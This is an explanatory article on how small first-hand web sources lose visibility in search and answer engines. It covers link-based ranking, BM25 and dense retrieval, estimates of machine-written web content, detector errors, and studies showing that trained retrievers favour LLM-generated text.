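# Keeping small first-hand sources findable as machine-written text fills the web

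## What is a first-hand source, and how does a search system choose what to show?

First-hand sources are texts by people who saw, did, measured or officially recorded what they report. Historians class many of them as "primary sources", a category that also includes letters, photographs and tools. On the web, many first-hand sources are on small sites, such as a personal blog, a town newspaper's website or a page where an amateur posts rainfall readings. People find these pages largely through search engines and, increasingly, through AI systems that search the web and write an answer. Both have to pick a handful of pages out of billions. Small first-hand sources now compete for those places with synthetic text (text written wholly or mostly by a language model), some of which is rewritten from those same sources.

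### Three kinds of source, and an invented flood

A personal essay describes something the writer lived through, such as a course of cancer treatment or a season on a fishing boat. A local report is written by a journalist who went to the meeting or talked to residents at their homes. A self-published record is a set of minutes, logs or measurements that its creator puts online, such as a parish council's minutes or a hobbyist's battery tests.

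"First-hand" describes a text's relation to a particular claim more than the text as a whole. A reporter who sat through a council meeting is a first-hand source for the vote, but a second-hand source for a councillor's story about a burst pipe. A first-hand account can still be false, because witnesses misremember and anyone can pretend on a website to have been somewhere. But later accounts take the fact from the witness's text or from another witness, and a reader who doubts them has to go back to those sources to check.

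Suppose the river floods Weir Lane in the fictional town of Osierford one night. A resident posts an account on a personal site that no other site links to. The resident is the only person to record that water came up through the culvert under the lane at 4:10 a.m., some forty minutes before the river topped its bank, which suggests the culvert was blocked. Two days later the local paper publishes a report. Its reporter has walked the lane and interviewed a council engineer, but takes the timing from the resident's account and credits the resident by name without a link. Within a week, twenty other sites each publish a machine-written rewrite of the paper's report. Most of the rewrites replace the culvert with "drainage problems", and none names the resident.

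### Authority and popularity

The resident has authority on when the water came, and from where, because they were in a position to know. Popularity is different: it depends on links, visits and clicks, and the resident's page has almost none. Google (2022) added first-hand "experience" to expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness in the guidelines for the human raters who evaluate its search results, but those guidelines do not directly influence rankings.

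Ranking software cannot observe whether a writer was present at the events they describe. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, a paper from the late 1990s, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg illustrated the difficulty with the query "Harvard". Over a million pages used the word, and the university's home page was not the one that used it most. Kleinberg suspected that no measure based only on a page's content could adequately assess its authority. Links offered an alternative, because a person who links to a page makes a small judgement about it, and software can count millions of links.

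Ranking by links makes a page's standing depend on whether other authors link to it. Well-linked authors are often placed to know about their subject, because people tend to link to those who know, but a witness whom nobody has noticed yet gets no standing this way. Pages can also attract many links without being good sources on the topic searched for. When Kleinberg ranked pages related to the query "java" by the number of links pointing to them, the top places included the Amazon Books home page and advertisements for Caribbean holidays. Kleinberg's remedy was to look for "hubs", pages that link to several good sources on the same topic, and to give more weight to their links.

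PageRank, the link measure Google started with, follows a similar intuition. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page describe a surfer who clicks on links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability that the surfer visits it. Each page passes on its score in equal shares to the pages it links to, so a single link from a prominent page can outweigh many from obscure ones. A page without incoming links, like the resident's, has only a small baseline score. A link from the local paper would have raised it.

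Brin and Page justified the measure by saying it matched people's own sense of importance. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) describes the method as measuring human interest and attention, which amounts to popularity. Popularity was a sensible stand-in for authority, given the problem at the time. Kleinberg distinguished broad queries, where the engine must pick the best few of thousands of relevant pages, from specific queries, which very few pages can answer. Link counting serves broad queries. A query about the culvert on Weir Lane is specific, but twenty rewrites make it look broad by adding to the number of relevant pages.

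Google today uses far more than links. Its guide to its ranking systems still lists PageRank among the core ones, alongside systems for local news and original content. In the US antitrust case against Google, the U.S. Department of Justice released notes of a call with a Google engineer as a trial exhibit. The notes describe PageRank as a signal of distance from a known good source that feeds into a page-quality score, and they mention a popularity signal built on data from the Chrome browser. Another exhibit from the department describes Navboost, which measures how often users click on a given page for a given query over the latest thirteen months, so a page that has never appeared in the results has no clicks to measure.

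Two items in the same record suggest that popularity is not the only factor. In a passage of its 2025 opinion reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, the court found that most of Google's quality signal comes from the web page itself. Internal Google slides also list "popularity" and "authority" as separate aspects of search quality, and describe the association between user behaviour and the quality of results as "tenuous". So people at Google knew the difference, but that doesn't give them a way to measure whether a writer has first-hand knowledge, and a quality score based on the text can reward a polished rewrite as readily as a first-hand account.

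### Crawling and indexing

Google divides its search engine's work into crawling, indexing and serving, and warns that not all pages make it through each stage. A crawler is a program that downloads pages. Because there is no central register of the web, it finds new pages by following links from pages it already knows, or from a list of addresses (a sitemap) that a site's owner submits. If no page the crawler knows links to the resident's site and the resident has submitted nothing, the crawler won't find the account. A newspaper's reports can also be lost at the crawling stage if they are behind a login.

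Popularity already affects crawling. Google's *Optimize your crawl budget* says that the web exceeds the company's ability to explore it, and that crawlers tend to return more often to popular addresses. The guide is mainly for sites with ten thousand pages or more, so a personal site with forty posts is unlikely to run out of crawl budget. It is more likely that the crawler has not found the site, or is slow to return when the resident adds a correction.

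Next the engine analyses the page and decides whether to store it in the index, the database that it will search later. Google doesn't guarantee that any page will be indexed, and lists low-quality content as one common reason for leaving a page out. It also groups pages with similar content and usually shows the most representative one, called the "canonical" page. A near-copy of the resident's account on a bigger site could therefore become the canonical page, leaving the original as an alternate that few searchers see. A reworded copy may not be grouped with the original, and would then compete with it as a separate page in the index. Google has systems meant to show original reporting ahead of pages that merely cite it, and offers markup that site owners can use to identify the primary version. Its guide gives no figures on how often these measures work.

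### Finding candidates

A search system can't closely examine every stored page for each query. A retriever, the part that picks candidate pages, makes the first selection using a calculation that takes little computing power. Google's Pandu Nayak testified that the company uses signals to score tens of thousands of documents and keeps the top few hundred, according to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*.

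BM25 is a standard formula for such a first cut. It scores a page *d* for a query *q* by the query words that the page contains:

$$\text{score}(d,q)=\sum_{i \in q}\frac{tf_i}{k_1\left((1-b)+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)+tf_i}\;\cdot\;\log\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}$$

The sum runs over the words of the query. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In it, *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number that contain word *i*. The fraction grows with *tf<sub>i</sub>*, the number of times the word occurs on the page. It stays below 1, so a tenth occurrence adds much less than a second, and the constant *k*<sub>1</sub> sets how quickly the growth levels off. The term in the inner brackets corrects for length by comparing the page's length *dl* with the average length *avdl*, and the constant *b* sets how much extra length lowers a page's score. Engineers commonly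 choose *k*<sub>1</sub> between 1.2 and 2, and *b* between 0.5 and 0.8.

Suppose the collection holds a million pages, of which 20,000 contain "flood" and 500 contain "culvert". Using natural logarithms, the two words weigh about 3.9 and 7.6. Let *k*<sub>1</sub> be 1.5, and suppose two pages of average length are scored for the query "flood culvert". The resident's account has "flood" once and "culvert" three times, so it scores 0.40 × 3.9 + 0.67 × 7.6, or about 6.6. A rewrite with "flood" ten times and no "culvert" scores 0.87 × 3.9, or about 3.4. Exact word matching can therefore favour a small original if the searcher knows the distinctive word. For the query "flood" alone, the rewrite scores higher, at about 3.4 against 1.6 for the resident's account. If the resident had written only of "the water", the account would have scored zero on that query.

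Dense retrievers were a response to this dependence on shared vocabulary. The design in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) uses two neural networks, an encoder *E<sub>P</sub>* for passages and an encoder *E<sub>Q</sub>* for questions. Each turns a text into a vector, a list of *m* numbers, and the score is the inner product of the two vectors:

$$s(q,p)=E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}E_Q(q)_j\,E_P(p)_j$$

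The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and returns the passages with the highest totals. Because the encoders work separately, the system can compute all the passage vectors in advance and encode only the question when it arrives (*RocketQA*, 2020). Each training example contains a question, one suitable passage and several unsuitable ones, and the encoders are trained until the suitable pairs score higher. A passage about water rising through a drain can then match "flood culvert" without sharing a word with it. Google has a model of this type called RankEmbed, which places queries and documents in the same vector space, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

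The inner product doesn't account for who wrote a passage or whether that person was present. If the training examples favour a certain style, the scores will too. This is one way source bias, a tilt towards machine-written wording, could arise.

### Reordering and display

A reranker is a slower model that reorders the candidates. The usual type, a cross-encoder, reads the query and a candidate together, so it can judge how their words relate, but it can't score candidates before the query arrives. *Building a Modern Search Ranking Stack*, by the engineer slavadubrov (2026), describes a demonstration that runs BM25 and a dense retriever side by side, merges their lists, and passes the result to a cross-encoder and then to a language model. On a set of Amazon product searches, the full chain raised NDCG@10, a score for how well the first ten results are ordered, from 0.585 with BM25 alone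 to 0.717. The language model contributed the largest single gain, 0.072. Product search differs greatly from a query about a culvert, but commercial web search can have the same layers. On the blog of the search-software company Vespa, Bratseth quotes Perplexity, an AI search company, describing its own pipeline, which starts with fast word-based and vector-based scorers and ends with cross-encoders.

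This order matters for small sites because a reranker can only reorder the pages it receives. If the first stage ranks the resident's account 900th and the reranker takes only the top 300 candidates, it never scores the account, even if it would have ranked it as the best evidence.

Before showing results, Google also filters out near-duplicates and generally shows no more than two listings from one site among the top results. The two-listing limit keeps one large publisher from filling the page, but it doesn't limit twenty rewrites of the same source on twenty different domains.

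### When the result is an answer

An answer engine is a public product that searches the web and replies with a written answer and citations. Most build on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages fetched for the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the method under that name. Facts stored in a language model's parameters are hard to update and hard to trace to a source, so the researchers added an outside store that the model could retrieve text from. The system wrote more specific and more factual language than a comparable model without the store.

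*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) divides the process into retrieval, knowledge integration and generation. In a web product, the software first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A retriever and usually a reranker then select passages, often a few paragraphs from each page. The software puts the question and those passages in the model's context, the text available to the model as it writes. The model writes an answer, and the product adds links to some of the pages it used.

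Here a small source can be lost in two more ways. Its passage may be left out of the context, or it may contribute to the answer while the citation goes to another page that tells the same story. If the context includes five passages about Osierford, one from the local paper and four from rewrites, the answer will probably mention heavy rain and drainage problems. It can include the time of 4:10 only if the paper's passage does, and a citation would then lead to the paper. Even so, the reader may not follow the citation. According to *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, a self-contained answer greatly reduces the need to visit the pages behind it.

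The cutoff may become less strict. Ryen White of Microsoft Research told Communications of the ACM that the list of ten links suits human limits, and that a language model could process hundreds or thousands of documents without a ranking. If the crawler had found the resident's account, a model with room for all twenty-two Osierford pages would at least receive it, alongside many others that agree with each other.

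## How much of the web is machine-written?

In the hypothetical Osierford example, one local report has twenty machine-written rewrites. Several research groups have estimated how much of the web's text is machine-written, but they don't count rewrites separately. Their latest estimates range from a tenth of all pages to half of new articles. Both are well below the 90% of online content that a 2022 Europol report predicted by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things. They also depend on AI-text detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a text and can be wrong.

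### From a tenth of pages to half of new articles

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), reports significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages drawn at random from a July 2026 snapshot of the web. The snapshot came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives publicly accessible pages about once a month, and the researchers checked the pages with a detector called Open Pangram. They did the same for 48 earlier snapshots and found that the share of pages with these signs began to climb in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

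Many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT. Among pages in the July snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. But only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot have a date in their code, and the Pew Research Center cautions that these pages are not a random sample.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of the web, had captured for the first time, taking at most one page from each site. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector classed about 35% of these new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The Pew figure is also about 35%, but the match is partly luck. The Pew figure pools everything dated since November 2022, including the early months when machine text was rare, while the Internet Archive figure covers only pages that were new in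 mid-2025.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing agency, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026). The agency ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results. Mostly machine-written articles reached 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two years, and have stayed at about half since early 2025. The share can be much lower on a single site. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) tested new English Wikipedia articles in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, and their detectors flagged a little over 5%.

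*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count, covering 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. After correcting for detector errors, it estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

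*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) instead counts whole sites that consist mostly of machine text. Such sites made up 2.0% of those that first appeared in its archive sample in late 2022. The share peaked at 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for early 2026. The researchers suspect the share dipped because their detector misses text from newer language models, and they treat all their figures as lower bounds. Across the full sample of 117,069 sites from 2020 to 2026, the share was 7.3%.

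### Why the figures differ

| Study | What it sampled | What counts as machine-written | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Detector score of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in the same snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release | As above | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph is AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
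| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Most of the article | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Any AI-generated or AI-edited text, after error correction | 24% |
| He and Govindan | English prose sites new to the archive, early 2026 | Most of the site's prose, judged from 15 pages | 20.9% |

The machine-written share depends heavily on the age of the pages. In the Pew data, it more than triples when only dated pages from after ChatGPT's release are counted. The type of page matters too, and Graphite's sample includes only articles, which leaves out pages such as shop listings and home pages. Length also matters. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contained machine text, compared with 15% of the shortest pages they considered.

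The hardest gap to explain is between two studies that used the same archive and the same detector within weeks of each other. Visokay and colleagues put the machine-written share of English-only pages at 32.8%, three times the Pew figure. They had dropped pages with little text, which removes about four in ten of the archive's pages, and had corrected for machine text that the detector missed. They calculated that without those two steps the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages, which is closer to Pew's 10% but still above it. The two groups also set different thresholds and extracted the text differently, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

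The trends also differ, since Graphite's series has been flat since early 2025 while the share of all pages has risen faster. Both can be true, because even if half of new articles are machine-written every year, the share of all pages will rise as new pages join the old ones. Machine text may also be spreading on pages that aren't articles, and on sites that people used to write themselves. He and Govindan compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites that had both. The newer pages looked clearly more machine-written on 14% of the sites, compared with about 1% when the researchers shuffled the dates.

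### Which sites have the most

Machine text is more common on commercial domains than on others. In the Pew samples from early 2026, the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimates for August 2026 are higher but follow the same pattern, at 29.5% for .com and about 6% for .edu and .gov.

Visokay and colleagues also sorted sites by PageRank, the link measure described in the previous section. In the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained machine text. In the bottom tier, which holds nine-tenths of all domains, 27.5% did. The bottom tier consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, so a page like the Osierford resident's would be in the part of the web with the most machine text.

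In their Common Crawl sample, He and Govindan found that personal and organisational sites were rarely machine-dominated. About 80% of the machine-dominated sites had a clear financial motive, such as advertising or selling a service, compared with 60% of other sites. A search engine that treated a lack of links as a sign of machine text would therefore penalise personal sites with few links, even though most machine-dominated sites are commercial. Local newspapers also use language models. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. It found AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly in small local outlets.

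### How detectors work and fail

Pangram's detectors are supervised classifiers, neural networks trained on texts by people and texts by language models to tell the two apart. Open Pangram, the freely downloadable version, gives each text a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human text.

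Binoculars, the detector that He and Govindan used, needs no labelled examples. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. But a text on an odd subject can have high perplexity whoever wrote it. Binoculars therefore runs two similar models and divides the text's perplexity under one of them by a measure of how improbable the other's predictions are under that same model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

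Both methods produce false positives. Binoculars tends to flag text that language models have memorised, which led He and Govindan to misclassify a site that hosts the Bible. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on pages from before 2022, when there was almost no machine text to find. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were setting off the detector.

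Detectors also miss machine text, especially when it is short, in a language other than English, or from a newer model. In one test that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars missed 4% of machine texts with 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 20% of those with 128. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English machine texts in one set. In September 2026 He and Govindan made 67 sites with the website builder Wix's AI tool, and their method recognised none. Pangram's commercial detector did recognise the new Wix text, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

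There is no obviously right way to classify text that a person and a model wrote together. On a set of such essays and scientific texts, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. If the Osierford resident had asked a chatbot to tidy up the account of the flood, the account would still be a first-hand source, but a count that includes AI-edited pages might include it.

Tests on clean examples can make a detector look better than it is in practice. Graphite had three language models write articles and found that its detectors missed fewer than 2% on average. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and found that neither made an error on 200 human and 200 machine texts. It then tested them on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had reported as AI-written. Pangram classed 33 of the articles (31.4%)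 as human, and GPTZero about 30%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos could not confirm that a machine had written every article, so the true miss rate may be lower. Both detectors classified 23 of the articles as human-written. If they were right about all 23, Pangram missed 10 of the remaining 82, or 12%.

Even a low rate of detector error can have serious consequences for an individual writer. In He and Govindan's example, 5% of sites are machine-dominated and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if the detector caught every machine-dominated site, about one in six of the sites it flagged would be wrongly flagged. Visokay and colleagues note that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

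### Correcting a count for detector errors

Errors do less damage to an estimate for a large collection, because a researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them. Two rates matter: the detection rate, which is the share of machine-written pages that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of human-written pages that it flags. The flagged pages are a mixture of both kinds:

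$$\text{observed share}=\text{true share}\times\text{detection rate}+(1-\text{true share})\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

Solving for the true share gives:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{observed share}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

In the Pew Research Center's figures for .com pages, for example, the detector flagged 1.09% in early 2021, before ChatGPT, and 9.35% in early 2026. Pew thinks the early flags are likely to include misclassified human text, so 1.09% is a rough false-positive rate. If the detector catches 95% of machine-written pages, the true share in 2026 is (9.35 − 1.09) / (95 − 1.09), or about 8.8%. If it catches only 69%, the share is (9.35 − 1.09) / (69 − 1.09), or about 12.2%.

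The 95% is an optimistic assumption. The 69% comes from Allaham and Diakopoulos's test, which used Pangram's paid service on a different kind of material and had uncertain labels. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram itself on a public benchmark and measured a detection rate of 72%, which would put the true share at about 11.6%. However, they used a different threshold, so their rate may not apply here either.

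None of these corrections brings the Pew figure close to the 29.5% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for .com. The detector would have to miss about seven in ten machine-written pages for the two figures to match. Much of the gap probably comes from how each group chose and processed its pages.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the same correction. They let the false-positive rate vary with a page's language, length, domain and number of links, and allowed both error rates to shift once after 2021. Most variants of their model put the overall machine-written share between 22% and 24%. Without the shift, the estimate rose to 27.7%. In a small trial where the false-positive rate could keep drifting, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%.

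Researchers can assume that web pages from before 2022 are human-written, but they have no such baseline for 2026, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more machine text or a less accurate detector. The trial's model was meant to draw on two detectors, but Binoculars did little better than chance on ordinary web pages, so the result rests mostly on Open Pangram. The best available estimate is still that about a quarter of pages with a reasonable amount of text are machine-written, but it is less certain than the published range of 22.9% to 24.4% implies.

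### What the counts leave out

Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their sample and found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a given month and the rate of false claims. They did find that two pages classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were, on average, 33% more similar in meaning than two human-written pages.

The counts also don't measure how often people see these pages, because each page counts once however many readers it has. He and Govindan found 18 sites, all earning money through one advertising account, that together held over 290,000 posts, which can add a lot to a page count even if hardly anyone opens them. Graphite did not measure traffic, but suspects that machine-written articles get less of it than human ones. Search results and the pages that answer engines cite are somewhat closer to what people see. He and Govindan classed 13.6%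 of the sites they could assess from Bing results in 2025 as machine-dominated, and Allaham and Diakopoulos found that about 16% of the pages they could check among those cited by four answer engines were AI-generated.

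## Do ranking models prefer machine-written text?

Machine-written pages can fill search results simply by being numerous. They would fill more if ranking software also scored a machine's wording above a person's wording of the same facts. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They used two collections, scientific abstracts (SciFact) and encyclopedia pages (NQ320K), in which every human text has a machine-written version, and ran the same queries over both versions together. The neural retrievers tended to rank the machine-written versions higher, an effect the researchers named "source bias".

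Dai and eight co-authors then built a larger benchmark, *Cocktail* (2024), which pairs human passages with model-written versions that have the same meaning. According to its code repository, it has 16 datasets, ranging from web search to Covid research and financial forums. The two versions of a passage should answer a query equally well, so a consistent gap in their ranks has to come from the wording.

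Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Dai and colleagues suggested that synthetic text has a more focused meaning and less noise, which makes it easier to match. Others have pointed to the similar architecture of retrievers and language models, the low perplexity of synthetic text, or the retrievers' training data.

### Measuring source bias

The early studies compared human and synthetic texts using NDCG, a ranking score that gives credit only for results people have labelled relevant. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed how this can mislead. In its example, human texts hold six of the top ten places, including the first two. But nobody has labelled the first two results, so the sum behind NDCG comes to 0.93 for the synthetic texts and 0.68 for the human ones.

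Their alternative, the normalized discounted source ratio (NDSR), ignores relevance. It is the share of exposure that a source *c* receives in the top results, with higher places counting for more:

$$\text{NDSR}_c@5=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\cdot[\text{result } i \text{ comes from } c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. ΔNDSR@5 is the human share minus the synthetic share. It runs from −1, when all five results are synthetic, to +1, when all five are human.

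Suppose human texts rank first and fourth, and synthetic texts rank second, third and fifth. The weights of the five places are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. The human texts get 1.43 of that, or 48.5%, and the synthetic texts get 1.52, or 51.5%. ΔNDSR@5 is therefore about −0.03. The synthetic texts hold three of the five places, but the top place carries so much weight that exposure is nearly even.

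Since the two shares add up to 1, a score of −0.10 means human texts get 45% of the exposure and synthetic texts 55%. The score alone can't show whether the ranking model is biased or the synthetic texts are better answers. The paired design has to rule out the second explanation, so the results depend on how faithful the rewrites are to the originals. Cocktail reports that a hand check of a sample found the meaning highly consistent.

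### Retrievers trained on relevance labels

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 dense retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail datasets. Five had been trained on relevance labels, which record the passages people judged to answer a query. These labels usually come from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of web-search questions and passages.

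These five retrievers favoured synthetic text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, and the bias was statistically significant in 61. Each retriever's average gap was between −0.099 and −0.115, so synthetic text typically got about 55% of the exposure. The largest gap was −0.340, for coCondenser on Covid research, where synthetic text got two-thirds of the exposure.

The other eight retrievers gave mixed results. Five were general-purpose embedding models, which turn text into vectors for many tasks besides search. One of them, GTE, leaned toward machine-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while another, BCE, leaned toward human-written text on 12. The remaining three were unsupervised, meaning they were trained on raw text without relevance labels. One of these, SimCSE, leaned toward human-written text on 13 datasets.

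To isolate the effect of the labels, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the three unsupervised retrievers, continuing their training with labelled examples from MS MARCO. On MS MARCO's own passages, Contriever went from a clear lean toward human-written text (+0.280) to an almost even split (+0.012).

| Retriever | ΔNDSR@5 on MS MARCO, before → after | Datasets leaning synthetic, before → after | NDCG@5 on MS MARCO, before → after |
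|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.280 → +0.012 | 7 → 12 of 14 | 0.504 → 0.676 |
| E5 (unsupervised) | +0.094 → −0.044 | 8 → 13 of 14 | 0.575 → 0.711 |
| SimCSE | +0.384 → −0.053 | 1 → 13 of 14 | 0.245 → 0.630 |

Each retriever's architecture stayed the same throughout, so a resemblance to language models can't explain the change. Search quality rose sharply with fine-tuning, as the last column shows, which is why engineers do it anyway.

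After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, 34 of the 42 scores across the three retrievers moved towards synthetic text and eight moved away from it. On HotpotQA, a set of encyclopedia questions, Contriever's strong lean towards synthetic text shrank from −0.273 to −0.004. Fine-tuning seems to move retrievers towards a similar, fairly mild lean towards synthetic text, wherever they start.

Xion and Nejdl (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They used the older measure, the gap between the human and synthetic NDCG scores, and reported it as a percentage of the scores' average (their printed formula divides by the sum, but their figures match the average). Judged by the top result alone, unsupervised Contriever favoured human text by 19.9% on SciFact and 17.7% on NQ320K. The version fine-tuned on MS MARCO favoured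 synthetic text by 25.5% and 22.6% on the same datasets.

Contriever is their most convincing case because they used a public fine-tuned version that searches well. They fine-tuned three other retrievers themselves, and these mostly became much worse at finding relevant passages, so a shift in source bias there means little. One fell from 21.7 to 3.0 out of 100 on the human half of SciFact.

Whether the retrievers favoured human or synthetic text depended heavily on their training data. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned the four unsupervised retrievers on the human text of NQ320K, all four favoured human text, by 32.6% to 96.4%. After fine-tuning on the synthetic version of the same collection, three of the four favoured synthetic text. Contriever went from favouring human text by 96.4% to favouring synthetic text by 49.7%. An engineer who trains a retriever on pages scraped from today's web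 could therefore create a bias unintentionally.

A result from Huang and colleagues conflicts with this. They tested a public retriever of the design described in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, trained only on Natural Questions, the set of Google queries answered from Wikipedia that NQ320K derives from. It leaned toward synthetic text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. Xion and Nejdl tested their retrievers on the same collection they had trained them on, so the retrievers may have learned the particular wording of its human passages. That would explain a lean toward human text that doesn't carry over to other collections, but neither group tested the idea.

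Length seems to explain a good part of the effect. Cocktail's rewrites are mostly 5% to 20% shorter than the originals, and dense retrievers tend to score short passages higher. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with rewrites that were longer than the originals and came from another language model. Averaged over the five label-trained retrievers and all 14 datasets, ΔNDSR@5 shrank from about −0.105 to −0.047. Some of that reduction may come from the change of model, and the longer rewrites put synthetic text at a disadvantage it wouldn't have at equal length.

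### How training can reward fluency

Dense retrievers usually learn by contrastive training, on queries that each come with one passage labelled relevant (the positive) and several others (the negatives). The training software adjusts the retriever to reduce this loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+\sum_{j}e^{s(q,d_j^-)}}$$

Here *s* is the relevance score, *d*⁺ is the positive and the *d<sub>j</sub>*⁻ are the negatives. The loss falls when the positive's score rises relative to the negatives' scores. The retriever can lower the loss using any feature that separates the positive from the negatives, even one unrelated to meaning.

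Fluency can help a model tell positives from negatives because the two come from different sources. Positives are passages that people picked as good answers, often from well-edited pages. Engineers usually take negatives from the rest of the collection, which is more uneven. They particularly want "hard" negatives, which they find by searching for passages that share words with the query but that nobody has labelled as answers. Huang and colleagues found that the positives in MS MARCO had lower perplexity than the other passages, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Cocktail's rewrites also had lower perplexity than the human originals, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

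With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the score that minimises the loss is, apart from a constant for each query:

$$s_{\text{best}}(q,d)=\log\frac{P_{+}(d\mid q)}{P_{-}(d\mid q)}$$

Here *P*₊ is the probability that the passage turns up as a positive for the query, and *P*₋ the probability that it turns up as a negative. Huang and colleagues split this score into a part that depends on meaning, *m*, and a part that depends on surface features, *a*, such as fluency:

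$$s_{\text{best}}(q,d)=\log\frac{P_{+}(m\mid q)}{P_{-}(m\mid q)}+\log\frac{P_{+}(a\mid q,m)}{P_{-}(a\mid q,m)}$$

The second part is zero only if positives and negatives with the same meaning are equally fluent. Suppose that, among passages with the same content, 60% of the positives are polished but only 40% of the negatives are. A polished passage then gains log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and a rough one loses the same amount. The difference of 0.81 does not depend on what the passages report, and in the loss formula it makes the polished passage 2.25 times as likely as the rough one to be the positive.

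A retriever trained only on human text could learn to favor polished writing. It would then score a smooth rewrite of the Osierford resident's account higher than the original, even though the two have the same content.

Huang and colleagues looked for a preference for machine-written text in the vectors that retrievers assign to passages. They subtracted the vector of each human passage from the vector of its machine rewrite, and found that the differences tended to point the same way across datasets. This direction was also similar to the average difference between passages treated as relevant and irrelevant in MS MARCO. Individual passages varied widely, and for one encyclopedia entry the difference pointed the opposite way.

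The best evidence comes from experiments that changed only the negatives used in training. When the negatives were other queries' positives, and so equally polished, the average ΔNDSR@5 was −0.023. Adding one hard negative per query from the wider collection moved it to −0.097, and using only hard negatives moved it to −0.109. To test whether the difficulty of hard negatives caused the bias, Huang and colleagues used BM25 to find hard negatives among other queries' positives, and the average was again −0.023. The polish of the negatives therefore matters more than their difficulty. They still call the training labels a plausible contributor to source bias, not its only cause, because changing the negatives can alter other things too.

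### The dispute over perplexity

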